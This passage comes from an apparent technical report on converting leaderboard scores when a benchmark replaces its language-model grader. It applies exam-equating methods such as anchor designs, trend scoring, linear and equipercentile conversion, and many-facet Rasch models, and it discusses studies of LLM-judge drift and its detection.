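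Lord proved that no single conversion can satisfy the definition unless the scores are perfectly reliable or the forms are strictly parallel, meaning their scores are indistinguishable. For example, suppose each system averages the same score under both graders, but the new grader's scores vary twice as much from run to run. A straight-line conversion can then match the old grader's averages or its variation, but not both. Matching the variation would require halving the differences between scores, so two systems that average 60 and 80 under both graders would be only 10 points apart after conversion.

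Strictly parallel forms need no conversion, and no exam is perfectly reliable. Brennan (2010) notes in *First-order and Second-order Equity in Equating* that people sometimes conclude from this that equating is "either impossible or unnecessary".

Automated graders can come closer to perfect reliability than exams do. A test suite normally gives the same verdicts each time it runs on the same stored code, and one of Sunkavalli's models gave identical marks on every run at temperature zero. If two such graders put a fixed set of stored responses in the same order, their scores on those responses can be converted from one to the other. But the system being graded may answer differently the next time, so a claim about that system still involves chance.

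The usual reply to Lord is that the requirements are aims. Moses calls them aspirations that testing programmes are unlikely to meet perfectly. Center for Assessment's *A Matter of Indifference* (2019) describes equity as a tenet rather than a requirement for the same reason. Psychometricians have also defined weaker versions that a conversion can come close to satisfying. If $c$ is the conversion and $t$ is a system's true level, first-order equity requires equal averages at every level, and second-order equity requires equal variances:

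$$E[c(S_{\text{new}})\mid t] = E[S_{\text{old}}\mid t], \qquad \mathrm{Var}[c(S_{\text{new}})\mid t] = \mathrm{Var}[S_{\text{old}}\mid t]$$

In the earlier example where the old grader scored every system 12 points higher, adding 12 points to the new scores satisfies the first condition exactly and nearly satisfies the second. On a benchmark of 1,000 independent items, chance variation in system B's score has a standard deviation of 1.4 points under the old grader and 1.5 under the new one.

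Brennan explains why reliability should be high as well as equal. If the true scores on the two forms have a straight-line relationship, equal reliability is enough for first-order equity. Second-order equity also holds if the random error is the same size at every level. If the relationship is curved, neither kind of equity generally holds exactly, but both come closer to holding as reliability rises.

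Van der Linden's *Lord's Equity Theorem Revisited* gives a more radical reply. It accepts the theorem but drops Lord's assumption that everyone must share one conversion. If each level of ability can have its own conversion, any two forms that measure the same ability can be equated. Dorans (2013), answering an earlier version of this proposal, objected that it discards other requirements that are useful and testable. On a leaderboard, two systems with the same score from the new grader could receive different converted scores because someone had estimated one of them to be more capable, and developers would have good reason to complain.

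### The same conversion for every population

A conversion is population invariant if it is the same whichever group supplies the data. In *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests*, Dorans and Holland (2000) treat this as part of the definition of equating and point out that links between tests that can't be equated may vary from group to group.

Moses reports, for example, that the tables matching SAT scores with scores on the ACT, a rival admissions test, differ for men and women and across ethnic groups, largely because mathematics made up half of the SAT score used and a quarter of the ACT score. A conversion between two graders could vary in the same way if one gave half its marks for writing style and the other gave a quarter. The conversion would then depend on how well the systems in the sample wrote.

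Maintainers can check whether the conversion holds across groups, such as different companies' models, by estimating it separately for each. Later systems are a particular risk, because maintainers have to apply a conversion estimated on existing ones. Moses warns that some of the most serious problems with links arise when people estimate them on one group and apply them to another.

### Symmetry, and why regression fails

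The conversion must be symmetric, meaning that converting a score to the other scale and back returns the original number. Regression, the usual statistical method for predicting one quantity from another, doesn't meet this requirement.

Suppose that both graders' scores average 60 across a group of systems, with a standard deviation of 10, and that the two sets of scores correlate at 0.8. A system with 80 from the old grader is 20 points above average. Regression multiplies that distance by the correlation and predicts 76 from the new grader. A second regression, from new scores to old, turns 76 into 72.8. Low scores rise instead, from 40 to 44 and then to 47.2. A very high score is probably due partly to old-grader errors that favoured the system, and the new grader may not repeat them, so 76 is the best guess for this system. But if maintainers converted every old score this way, the leading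 old system would drop to 76, while an equally high-ranking system scored by the new grader would keep its 80 and appear 4 points better.

The same pull toward the mean can be mistaken for a fault in a grader. On the Portuguese essays, Sunkavalli's models averaged 62 points above the human marks for the weakest fifth and 216 points below them for the strongest fifth. This apparent compression of the scale may partly reflect the human marks, since some of the top essays had probably been marked generously. To test this, Sunkavalli took four sets of English essays that two people had marked independently, grouped the essays by the first person's marks, and compared the models' marks with the second person's. The compression remained in two sets, disappeared in one and reversed in the other.

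### Concordance and prediction

If two graders don't meet the requirements for equating, maintainers can still link the scores with a weaker method. A concordance matches scores that have the same rank within a stated group, and a prediction estimates the score a system would have received from the other grader. The table shows what a leaderboard could print in each case.

| Link | What it permits | What it forbids | Example sentence |
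|---|---|---|---|
| Equating | Ranking converted and original scores together | Treating the scores as proof of accuracy | "Scores from before and after the change of grader can be compared directly." |
| Concordance | Matching ranks within the group studied | Treating the match as the score a particular system would have received | "Among the 40 systems that both graders scored, 60 on the new scale ranks with 72 on the old." |
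| Prediction | Estimating a missing score, with a margin of error | Ranking estimates alongside actual scores, or using the formula in reverse | "The old grader would probably have given this system between 67 and 77." |

Moses reports a rule of thumb that a concordance is justified only if the two sets of scores correlate at 0.866 or more. At that point, knowing one score halves the typical error in predicting the other. Below it, testing organisations should use prediction instead. Two of Sunkavalli's models had an average correlation of 0.72 on single essays, which is well below this threshold, and more runs would not raise it above about 0.80. Scores for whole systems usually correlate more strongly, but if the systems range from very weak to very strong, the correlation can be high even when the graders disagree about the top few.

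Using a small group of systems limits what a link can establish. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) links two versions of METR's Time Horizon, which measures systems by the length of task they can complete. The new version revised the benchmark rather than just changing the grader. Across seven systems, a doubling on the old version went with a 2.3-fold increase on the new one. The 95% interval only just excludes an exact doubling, so the link is informative about those seven systems but weak support for converting other systems' scores.

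### Matching the old grader or the gold labels

A conversion to the old grader's scale estimates the score the old grader would have given. Maintainers may instead want to know how many responses are right, which means adjusting scores to match the gold labels. The two aims can require different corrections. On the FACTS test responses, the new panel's score was 9 points below the human raters' and the old panel's was 7 points above it. Matching the old panel therefore means adding 16 points to the new panel's score, while matching the human raters means adding 9.

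A better grader can make it impossible to match the old scale. Suppose the old grader accepts confident wrong answers and the new grader makes no mistakes. System A answers 70% of items correctly and admits that it doesn't know the rest. System B answers 60% correctly and gives confident wrong answers to another 10%. The old grader gives both systems 70, while the new one gives A 70 and B 60. No conversion of the old scores can reproduce this difference, because both systems start at 70. The new grader could match the old one only if it also accepted confident wrong answers.

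Adjusting both graders to gold labels can make their average scores comparable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked Sunkavalli's essays 133 points lower than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. After Sunkavalli adjusted each version using 100 essays with human marks, the average difference fell to 0.1 points. Marks for single essays improved much less. Across all twelve models, correcting the average reduced the typical error only from 191 points to 160, because the models still disagreed with the human marks on particular essays. This approach also requires gold labels for responses that both graders have scored, and it changes scores that a leaderboard has already published.

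## Collecting data that connect the old grader to the new

Maintainers can avoid converting scores if they have kept every response behind the leaderboard. They can run the new grader on all of the responses and publish the new scores, as Pozzobon and colleagues did for HELM's 37 systems. This works even if the old grader no longer exists. They need a conversion only if some responses are missing, if rescoring everything would cost too much, or if users still depend on the old scale, as the company with the 80-point threshold does.

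### What can be done with what is left

| What survives | What maintainers can do | What they have lost |
|---|---|---|
| Responses and both graders | Rescore everything, compare the graders verdict by verdict, and measure each grader's noise | Nothing yet |
| Responses and old verdicts, but no old grader | Rescore everything with the new grader and compare its verdicts with the old ones | Old-grader verdicts on new responses, and the old grader's noise unless someone stored repeated runs |
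| Published scores only | Run the systems again and grade the new responses with the new grader | Any comparison of two verdicts on one response, and any system that is no longer available |

The best time to collect data is before the old grader is shut down. Anthropic gave about two months' notice before retiring Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was long enough to have it regrade a sample of stored responses. The second set of verdicts, which nobody can produce after the shutdown, would show how often the old grader gives a different verdict on the same response.

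Saved scores from the old grader remain useful after it is no longer available. For example, anyone who has the texts behind Hartmann and colleagues' archive of Perspective API scores can run a replacement grader on those texts and compare the two sets of scores.

If only the published scores remain, maintainers have to run the old systems again. A system may answer differently the second time, and its provider may have changed it in the meantime. The gap between the published and new scores then reflects the change of grader, chance differences between the responses, and any change in the system.

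### Exam designs applied to graders

Moses describes several designs that testing organisations choose between for collecting data. In the single-group design, the same candidates take both forms of the test. Taking the first form can affect performance on the second, so in a counterbalanced version half of the candidates take the forms in the opposite order.

The single-group design, in which both graders score the same responses, is easy to use for a benchmark. With stored responses, it only requires another run of the new grader, whereas an exam board has to persuade people to sit a second paper. The order of grading doesn't matter as long as neither grader is given the other's verdict.

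In the equivalent-groups design, the organisation assigns candidates to the two forms at random, so any large difference in average scores should come from the forms. Rerunning an old system on a benchmark is similar, because the new responses are another random draw from the same system if its version and settings are unchanged.

The equivalent-groups design is less precise. In the earlier example, the two graders scored the same 1,000 responses at 56 and 44, a 12-point difference with a standard error of 1.2 points. If each grader had scored a separate set of 1,000 responses, the standard error would be 2.2 points, and reducing it to 1.2 would take about 3,400 responses per grader. Running a system again on the same items should give a standard error between 1.2 and 2.2 points, since a hard item is likely to be hard both times.

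The third design is for two groups that differ in ability. Each group takes a different form of the test, but both also answer a common set of questions, the anchor test, which shows how far apart the groups are. Leaderboards often have such groups because the old grader scored last year's systems and the new one scores this year's.

The most direct way to connect the two graders is to have both score an anchor set of stored responses. If no stored responses are available, maintainers could use a part of the benchmark whose grading hasn't changed, such as multiple-choice items marked by code. They would have to assume that the gap between old and new systems on those items predicts the gap on the free-text items.

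Exam boards that equate forms without checking the marking risk producing scores that are less comparable. Boyer (2018), in *Examining the Effects of Changes in Automated Rater Bias and Variability*, simulated tests whose automated graders changed in bias or consistency. The changes made equated scores less comparable, mainly for very high and very low scorers, and the effects were generally larger when the test had more written answers. Scores were affected slightly less under the anchor-test design than under the single-group design. But Boyer's single group consists of simulated candidates who take two different forms, so the result isn't evidence against having two graders score the same stored responses.

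### Rescoring a sample of old responses

When an exam board reuses an essay question, this year's markers may be harsher than last year's. Trend scoring is a way to check. The board mixes a sample of old essays in with the new ones, and the current markers grade them all without knowing which are old. Any overall shift in the old essays' scores must come from the marking, because the essays haven't changed.

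Educational Testing Service (ETS) uses trend scoring for the essays in the GRE, its graduate admissions test. *Evaluating and Maintaining Psychometric and Scoring Characteristics* (Robin and Kim, 2014) reports that markers rescored the essays of 1,308 candidates in March 2012 and again that August. The average scores were 3.53 and 3.56 on a scale from 0 to 6, and the two distributions were nearly identical.

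*Equating a Mixed-Format Test With and Without Constructed-Response Anchor Items* (Liao, Wang and Cao, 2019) measured what happens if a testing organisation skips the rescoring. The study used an ETS licensing test for new educators, with 80 multiple-choice questions and 7 written ones that made up 30% of the total score. ETS had given two forms of the test a second time, to new candidates and with new scorers. The questions stayed the same but the scoring could change, much as when a benchmark replaces its grader.

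The new scorers also rescored the written answers of about 500 earlier candidates per form. This lowered those candidates' average total by 0.84 points out of 114 on Form A and raised it by 0.72 points out of 113 on Form B. Liao and colleagues used the full rescoring, with two scorers per answer, as the standard for judging methods that take less work. They consider an error of more than half a point large for this test.

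| Method | Typical error, Form A | Typical error, Form B |
|---|---|---|
| No rescoring, old and new scores treated as equivalent | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Multiple-choice questions as the anchor, all earlier candidates | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| Multiple-choice questions as the anchor, rescored candidates only | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| Rescoring by one scorer instead of two | 0.33 or 0.41 | 0.31 or 0.27 |

The last row has two figures per form because either scorer could be the one kept. Full rescoring has no error here by definition, although it is also an estimate from about 500 people.

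The multiple-choice anchor did poorly even though multiple-choice questions made up 70% of the total score. Multiple-choice and written scores correlated at only about 0.70 after correction for random error, so a difference between groups on one part did not reliably predict the difference on the other. This anchor worked better than no rescoring for candidates near the middle and worse for those at the extremes. A benchmark that uses its code-marked items to connect two graders could have the same problem, and its best new systems would be at one of those extremes.

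One scorer was nearly as good as two, but the resulting conversion tended to be slightly too high for weak candidates and too low for strong ones. In normal scoring, an expert settles large disagreements between the two scorers, and Liao and colleagues attribute the errors to the absence of this step when there is only one scorer. A benchmark whose graders vote, or refer disputed responses to another model, should therefore grade its anchor responses the same way.

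### Using an unchanged grader to monitor a changing one

ETS has also used an automated essay-scoring program, e-rater, to check whether its human markers were changing. On the GRE, e-rater served as a check on the human score. Trapani, Bridgeman and Breyer (2014), in *Using Automated Scoring as a Trend Score*, examined about 356,000 essays written between October 2008 and June 2009. E-rater's average score on these essays was about 0.2 standard deviations higher than the human average, whereas the two averages had matched almost exactly in the study that preceded e-rater's introduction.

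The human markers might have become harsher, but the essays had changed too. Essays on one of the two tasks, for example, differed in length and mechanics. To separate the two explanations, ETS had current markers rescore 3,000 essays from 2006–2007 without seeing the original scores. The new scores were about 0.23 lower than the originals, close to the gap with e-rater. Trapani and colleagues concluded that the human standard had shifted.

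The usual agreement statistics gave little warning. Exact agreement between e-rater and the human marker fell from 59% to 57% of essays on one task and from 53% to 52% on the other.

A benchmark maintainer could do the same by using a fixed, downloadable model to monitor a hosted grader. The fixed model has to be consistent, even if it isn't a good grader. A growing gap between their scores could mean that the hosted grader has changed, or that newer systems write in a style that one of the two favours. Rescoring the same old responses with the hosted grader would show which explanation is right, as it did for ETS.

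### Why sampling by old score misleads

A maintainer who regrades only the failed responses can't detect that the new grader is harsher, because a fail can only stay a fail or become a pass. Sampling equal numbers of passes and fails produces a milder form of the same error. This is tempting when most responses pass, because a random sample would contain few fails.

Suppose a grader passes 80% of responses. When it grades them again, 3% of its passes turn into fails and 12% of its fails turn into passes. These changes cancel out, so its overall pass rate stays at 80%. The table shows the results of comparing this grader with itself on 1,000 responses, sampled in different ways according to their first verdict. In McNemar's test, which compares the number of changes in each direction, a $z$ below −2 suggests that the second run is more lenient.

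| Sample | Pass to fail | Fail to pass | Apparent change in score | McNemar's $z$ | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 passes, 200 fails (proportional) | 24 | 24 | 0 points | 0 | 0.85 |
| 500 passes, 500 fails (balanced) | 15 | 60 | +4.5 points | −5.2 | 0.85 |
| 200 passes, 800 fails | 6 | 96 | +9.0 points | −8.9 | 0.73 |

Two of the samples give strong evidence that the grader has become more lenient, even though it never changed. This happens because a sample with extra failures contains too many responses that failed the first time only by chance.

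Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, studied this problem in exams and note that it also arises when a revised scoring program replaces an older version. In their simulations, ordinary paired tests kept false alarms under control only when the sample had the same mix of scores as the original scoring. They recognise that a different mix can be justified. For example, the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a large American school survey, includes extra responses with rare scores to diagnose marking problems.

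Their solution is to compare the new grader with a second run of the old one, separately for each original score. Let $w_k$ be the share of all responses that first received score $k$ from the old grader. Among those responses, let $\bar{x}_k$ be the average score on the old grader's second run, $\bar{y}_k$ the average score from the new grader, and $s_k$ the standard error of the difference. The version that performed best in the simulations is

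$$E = \frac{\sum_k w_k(\bar{x}_k - \bar{y}_k)}{\sqrt{\sum_k w_k^2 s_k^2}}$$

If the two graders are equally severe, $E$ should be between about −2 and 2.

Suppose a new grader passes 30% of the responses that the old grader first failed, and fails 3% of those it first passed. In a balanced sample of 1,000, 150 verdicts change from fail to pass and 15 from pass to fail, so the score appears to rise by 13.5 points. But the old grader would have passed 12% of its own failures on a second run, so the change of grader accounts for only 18 of the 30 percentage points. Failures make up only 20% of the benchmark, so the actual change in score is 0.20 × 18, or 3.6 points. If each grader's figures come from a separate sample of 500 passes and 500 fails, $E$ is about −3.6. The new grader is more lenient, but by only about a quarter of the 13.5 points.

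In the simulations, this method raised a false alarm about 2% of the time, regardless of how the responses were sampled. The intended rate was 5%, so the test is slightly conservative.

If nobody stored a second run of the old grader, a simpler correction is to weight the sampled responses back to their original proportions. *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (Donoghue, McClellan and Hess, 2022) found that this corrects the expected value of each statistic, but the usual significance tests may still be wrong. The safest choice in that case is to regrade a proportional sample, or all stored responses if the new grader is cheap enough to run.

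### How many anchors, and which ones

The number of anchor responses depends on how often the graders disagree. If $D$ is the share of verdicts that differ and the maintainer wants a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus $h$ around the difference in scores, the required number is roughly

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\, D}{h^2}$$

If two graders disagree on 16% of responses, a margin of 2 points requires about 1,500 anchors and a margin of 1 point requires about 6,100. For two frontier models that disagree on 6.5%, the numbers are about 600 and 2,500. These figures assume independent responses, so drawing the anchors from many items is better than using twenty systems' responses to a few items. The anchors should also include responses from the strongest systems available, since the conversion will mostly be applied to newer systems.

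Maintainers shouldn't use the anchor responses to tune the new grader's instruction. If they adjust the wording until the new grader matches the old one on the anchors, the anchors will understate how much the graders differ on other responses.

Each grader should score the anchors at least twice to measure how often its verdicts change between runs. Two graders with the same tendencies would still disagree with each other that often. If each grader changes 5% of its verdicts between runs and the two graders disagree on 8%, only about 3 points of that disagreement come from a real difference between them. Further runs reduce this noise, but five runs over 200 responses are less informative than one run over 1,000 different ones.

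In benchmarks that compare pairs of responses, such as Arena-Hard, "anchor" instead means the reference system whose responses are compared with every other system's. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tried 22 systems as the anchor on Arena-Hard's 750 prompts. The strongest, OpenAI's o3, was the worst choice. It beat every other system on about 500 of the prompts, so those prompts gave no information about how the others compared.

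A comparison counted as informative if two systems got different verdicts against the reference. With o3 as the reference, 45% of comparisons were informative, compared with 61% for the mid-ranked o3 Mini. The choice of reference affected agreement with human rankings at least as much as the choice among the five graders did.

A maintainer who replaces the grader on such a benchmark should therefore keep the reference system's stored responses unchanged, or the effects of changing the grader and changing the reference will be mixed together. The reference can't stay fixed forever, though. Don-Yehiya and colleagues point out that it should be similar in ability to the systems being ranked, so a mid-ranked reference eventually becomes too weak. It is better to replace the reference and the grader at different times, and to use the old and new references side by side for a while.

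### Detecting a silent change in a hosted grader

Anchors can also reveal a change in the grader that nobody announced. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, considers a company that uses a language model to grade its product's responses continuously. If scores fall, either the product has got worse or the grader has changed. Li proposes keeping a fixed set of human-labeled responses and having the current grader score one of them at regular intervals. A change in the product can't affect those responses, so if their scores shift, the grader must have changed.

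Deciding when a shift is large enough to matter is difficult. People commonly run a significance test after every new observation, but each test is another chance of a false alarm. When Li did this on streams where nothing had changed, 75% eventually produced an alarm.

Li's alternative works like a series of bets that the grader has changed. For each anchor, with grader score $y$ and human label $h$ both between 0 and 1, it calculates the rescaled gap $g = (y - h + 1)/2$. Let $g_0$ be the average gap for the original grader. To test whether the grader has become more lenient, a running total starts at 1, and each new anchor score multiplies it by

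$$1 + \lambda\,(g - g_0)$$

The size of the bet, $\lambda$, depends only on earlier results, and the total never goes below zero. If the grader hasn't changed, the factor averages 1, so the total doesn't tend to grow. The probability that it ever reaches 100 is then at most 1%, however long the monitoring lasts. A second total, with the sign reversed, tests whether the grader has become more severe. One of Li's datasets has five grading criteria and therefore ten totals, so raising an alarm when any total reaches 100 keeps the overall chance of a false alarm to at most 10%.

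Li tested the method on a real change of model, from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which raised most average scores by 0.02 to 0.07 on the 0-to-1 scale. The table shows how often the method detected the change in streams of 1,200 items, with the switch after item 300.

| Anchor responses | How often one was scored | Detected, assistant responses | Detected, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Every 20 items | 7% | 7% |
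| 150 | Every 8 items | 62% | 38% |
| 200 | Every 5 items | 100% | 83% |

The number of anchors and the rate of scoring rose together, so the results don't show which mattered more. The rate probably accounts for much of the improvement. After the switch, the first setting allowed only 45 anchor scores and the last 180. Benchmark maintainers don't have to wait for evidence to build up, because they can rescore the whole anchor set each time they add a system.

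Too few anchors can also lead to the wrong diagnosis. In another test on the assistant responses, Li made the grader much harsher and left the product unchanged. With 50 anchors scored every 20 items, the monitor attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs. With 200 anchors scored every 5 items, it correctly attributed the change to the grader in all 60.

The guarantee against false alarms assumes that an unchanged grader always repeats its verdicts, because Li calculates $g_0$ from a single stored set of scores and treats it as exact. Hosted graders often vary between runs, so maintainers should average several runs to set the baseline. They may not need human labels to detect a change, since the old grader's stored scores could replace them in the formula. Human labels are still useful for judging whether the new grader is better.

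Li's method tracks average scores, so it can miss changes that cancel out. When Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro, the average correctness score on the assistant responses moved by only 0.008, but 30% of individual scores changed. Maintainers can detect such changes by comparing each new anchor score with the stored one and checking whether more scores have changed than the grader's usual noise would explain.

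## Computing a conversion between old and new scores

Once both graders have scored the same anchor responses, maintainers can calculate a conversion from one scale to the other. The simplest method corrects only the average difference between the graders. More flexible methods also correct the spread of the scores or the whole shape of their distribution, but they need more data. In the formulas below, $x$ is a score from the old grader and $y$ is the corresponding score on the new grader's scale.

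### Mean, linear and equipercentile conversion

A mean shift adds the difference between the graders' average scores:

$$y = x + (\bar{Y} - \bar{X})$$

Here $\bar{X}$ and $\bar{Y}$ are the old and new graders' averages for the same group of systems. The method assumes the gap between the graders is the same for weak and strong systems.

A linear conversion also adjusts the spread, using the two standard deviations:

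$$y = \bar{Y} + \frac{SD_Y}{SD_X}\,(x - \bar{X})$$

A system one standard deviation above the old average ends up one standard deviation above the new average. This conversion assumes that the two sets of scores have the same shape once their averages and spreads match. According to Moses, psychologists were already recommending this method over regression in 1922.

Equipercentile conversion makes no assumption about shape:

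$$y = G^{-1}(F(x))$$

$F(x)$ is the share of systems that score $x$ or lower with the old grader, and $G^{-1}$ gives the new-grader score with the same share of systems at or below it. The inputs are the complete lists of scores from both graders. The method assumes that these lists are long enough to estimate both distributions accurately.

The table applies all three methods to made-up scores for five systems.

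| System | Old grader | New grader | Mean shift | Linear | Equipercentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 40 | 36 | 30 | 26 | 32 |
| Q | 50 | 32 | 40 | 38 | 36 |
| R | 60 | 44 | 50 | 50 | 44 |
| S | 70 | 60 | 60 | 62 | 60 |
| T | 80 | 78 | 70 | 74 | 78 |
| Average | 60 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Standard deviation | 14.1 | 17.0 | 14.1 | 17.0 | 17.0 |

The mean shift subtracts 10 points from every old score. The linear conversion uses the ratio of the standard deviations, which is 1.2. T's old score of 80 is 20 points above the old average, so the conversion multiplies 20 by 1.2 and adds the result, 24, to the new average of 50, giving 74. The equipercentile conversion sorts the old and new scores and pairs them by rank. P's old score therefore converts to 32, although the new grader gave P 36 and Q 32.

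Suppose the leaderboard also lists a system that scored 65 with the old grader and whose responses are lost. The mean shift converts its score to 55, the linear method to 56, and the equipercentile method to 52, which is halfway between 44 and 60. The mean shift converts an old score of 90 to 80, and the linear method converts it to 86. The equipercentile method can't convert this score without an extra rule, because no system in the sample scored above 80. The linear method converts an old score of 15 to −4, which is below the bottom of the scale.

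The equipercentile column comes closest to the actual new scores, but this is weak evidence for the method, because its curve was fitted to those same scores. Testing organisations reduce the influence of chance by smoothing. Moses describes presmoothing, which replaces each list of scores with a smooth distribution that has the same average, variance and sometimes other features, and postsmoothing, which smooths the conversion curve itself. Both add a little bias but reduce random error. A third approach, kernel equating, replaces each score with a bell curve. Narrow curves give nearly the equipercentile result and very wide ones give nearly the linear result, so the width controls how flexible the conversion is. A more flexible conversion needs more data to support it.

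### The exact line for right-or-wrong graders

For right-or-wrong verdicts, a straight line can be exactly the right conversion. As shown earlier, a system with a share $t$ of truly right responses has an expected score of $a + Jt$, where $a$ is the grader's false-accept rate and $J$ is 1 minus both error rates. Solving the old grader's equation for $t$ gives

$$t = \frac{S_{\text{old}} - a_{\text{old}}}{J_{\text{old}}}$$

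This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists developed to correct disease rates for the errors of an imperfect test. Lee and colleagues and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) both use it to estimate a system's true accuracy. To get a conversion between graders, maintainers substitute this $t$ into the new grader's equation:

$$S_{\text{new}} = a_{\text{new}} + \frac{J_{\text{new}}}{J_{\text{old}}}\,(S_{\text{old}} - a_{\text{old}})$$

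The two 90%-accurate graders in the earlier example have false-accept rates of 0.16 (old) and 0.04 (new), and $J$ is 0.80 for both. The formula becomes $0.04 + (S_{\text{old}} - 0.16) = S_{\text{old}} - 0.12$, which is the 12-point shift.

The derivation assumes that each grader's error rates are the same for every system. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that if the rates differ, using one set for all systems can bias comparisons between them, and that the bias grows as $J$ shrinks.

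If the assumption holds, maintainers can use the linear conversion to find the same line without gold labels. Both graders' expected scores are then straight-line functions of $t$, so across a group of systems $SD_Y/SD_X$ equals $J_{\text{new}}/J_{\text{old}}$, apart from chance variation. A mean shift is correct only if the two values of $J$ are equal.

For the FACTS Grounding graders, $J$ was 0.17 for GPT-4o and 0.32 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the slope is 1.9. A 5-point gap between two systems under GPT-4o would become about 9 points under Gemini 2.5 Flash. The formula converts GPT-4o's 85% pass rate on the test responses to Gemini 2.5 Flash's 77%. This match is guaranteed because the error rates come from those same responses.

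For other responses the conversion would be almost useless, because GPT-4o barely separates right ones from wrong ones. The test set had only 68 wrong responses, which leaves a 95% interval for GPT-4o's $J$ of roughly 0.05 to 0.29. Even if Gemini 2.5 Flash's rates were known exactly, the slope could be anywhere from about 1.1 to 6. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that the variance of the estimated $t$ grows as $1/J^2$, so halving $J$ doubles the standard error.

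### The many-facet Rasch model

The methods above work with total scores. The many-facet Rasch model, which exam researchers use for essay marking, works with single verdicts and has separate parameters for the system, the item and the grader. If $P$ is the probability that a response passes, the right-or-wrong version is

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \theta - \delta - \alpha$$

where $\theta$ is the system's ability, $\delta$ is the item's difficulty and $\alpha$ is the grader's severity. All three are in units called logits. When the right-hand side is 0 the response has a 50% chance of passing, and when it is 1 the chance is 73%. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, use the version for rating scales, which gives the log-odds of one rating against the rating just below it. It subtracts a further threshold for each step up the scale, because moving from 4 to 5 may be harder than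 moving from 3 to 4.

Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, apply the model to benchmarks with language-model graders. They aim to estimate a system's ability independently of which grader marked it. They argue that the measurement has failed if a system drops in the ranking because a strict grader replaced a lenient one.

Severity in this model has a smaller effect near the ends of the scale, so converted scores stay between 0 and 100. A grader that is 1 logit more severe lowers a 50% chance of passing to 27%, but a 95% chance only to 87%. Under the model, a system that gets every answer wrong would pass almost nothing, whereas a grader with a 16% false-accept rate would pass 16% of that system's answers. The line based on error rates is therefore more realistic for graders that often accept wrong answers.

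The graders' severity can be estimated only if both graders score some of the same systems. Suppose the old grader scored only last year's systems and the new grader only this year's. Adding 1 to the ability of every new system and 1 to the new grader's severity would leave every predicted verdict unchanged, so the data can't distinguish strong systems with a severe grader from weaker systems with a lenient one. Using the same items in both years doesn't help, because the two changes cancel without any change in item difficulty.

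The two graders need to have scored at least one system in common, or be linked through other graders. If graders 1 and 2 share one system, and graders 2 and 3 share another, all three can go on one scale. Several shared systems are much better than one, since a single system's style may suit one of the graders. Software may print severity estimates even if nothing links the graders, because it usually sets some average to zero by convention. That convention, rather than the data, then determines how the old and new scores compare.

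The basic model also makes the strong assumption that all graders are equally consistent, and even the more general versions usually assume that a grader's severity is constant across everyone it marks (*Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, 2026). If both graders have scored every anchor response, taking the difference between their average scores is simpler and requires neither assumption. The Rasch model is more useful when different graders have scored different, partly overlapping sets of systems.

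### Keeping the old scale fixed

Refitting a Rasch model with the new grader's verdicts would change every system's estimated ability, including estimates already published. Fixed-parameter calibration avoids this by holding the old estimates constant and estimating only the new parameters.

Habba, Itzhak and colleagues (2026), in *Growing Pains*, used the method to add datasets to a set of benchmarks. They fitted the first dataset with a related model in which items also differ in how sharply they separate strong systems from weak ones. When they added another dataset, they kept the earlier items' parameters fixed and estimated only those of the new items. This put the new items on the existing scale, so old systems did not have to be rerun.

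Fixed-parameter calibration was tested on results for 395 systems on six datasets and 428 systems on 57 subject tests. With 100 anchor questions per dataset, the predicted scores were typically within 2 to 3 points of the full results. On the six datasets, predictions were unstable with 25 reference systems and became reliable at around 100, although 25 were enough for the subject tests. The method's advantage over averaging a random sample of questions shrank as the sample grew. With 100 questions per dataset, the correlation with the full ranking was 0.94 for fixed-parameter calibration and 0.91 for random sampling. With 200, it was 0.97 and 0.96.

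Habba and colleagues used this approach when the items changed, but it could also work when the grader changes. Maintainers would keep the abilities and item difficulties estimated from the old grader's verdicts and use the anchor responses to estimate only the new grader's severity. Sachdeva and Boudol did something similar with human ratings of hate speech. For 70 social media comments, each with more than 200 human annotations, they fixed the comments' scores and the survey questions' difficulties at the values estimated from those annotations. They then estimated the severity and rating thresholds of nine language models on that scale.

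The drawback is that the new grader has to fit the old one's scale. When Sachdeva and Boudol derived a separate scale from the nine models, using a larger set of comments, the order of the comments was nearly the same as on the human scale, with a correlation of 0.92. But the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide were much further apart than on the human scale, a difference that a single severity parameter can't describe.

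### Sunkavalli's test of the conversion methods

Sunkavalli tried several of these corrections on language models marking school essays. The full study covered 2,377 essays, 977 in Portuguese and 1,400 in English. Its 110,571 model calls cost about $460.

On the Portuguese essays, the twelve models' average marks ranged from 30 points above the human average to 189 below it. This 219-point spread, mentioned earlier, doesn't show up in the models' correlations with the human marks. On the English essays, the gap between the harshest and most lenient models was 15% to 33% of the scale, depending on the essay set. Two trained human markers differed by about 1%.

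The study included five replacements of one model by a later one from the same company, and all five changed the average mark significantly.

| Old grader | New grader | Change in average mark (out of 1000) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite | Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

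The two Claude Sonnet upgrades went in opposite directions, so a maintainer can't predict the next shift from the last one.

In an exploratory part of the study, Sunkavalli used 100 human-marked essays to convert each model's marks to the human scale, then measured the error on 400 others. The table also shows the effect of a 600 pass mark when Nova Lite, one of the harshest models, graded.

| Conversion | Typical error, average of 12 models | Essays wrongly failed by Nova Lite | Essays wrongly passed by Nova Lite |
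|---|---|---|---|
| None | 191 points | 56% | 1% |
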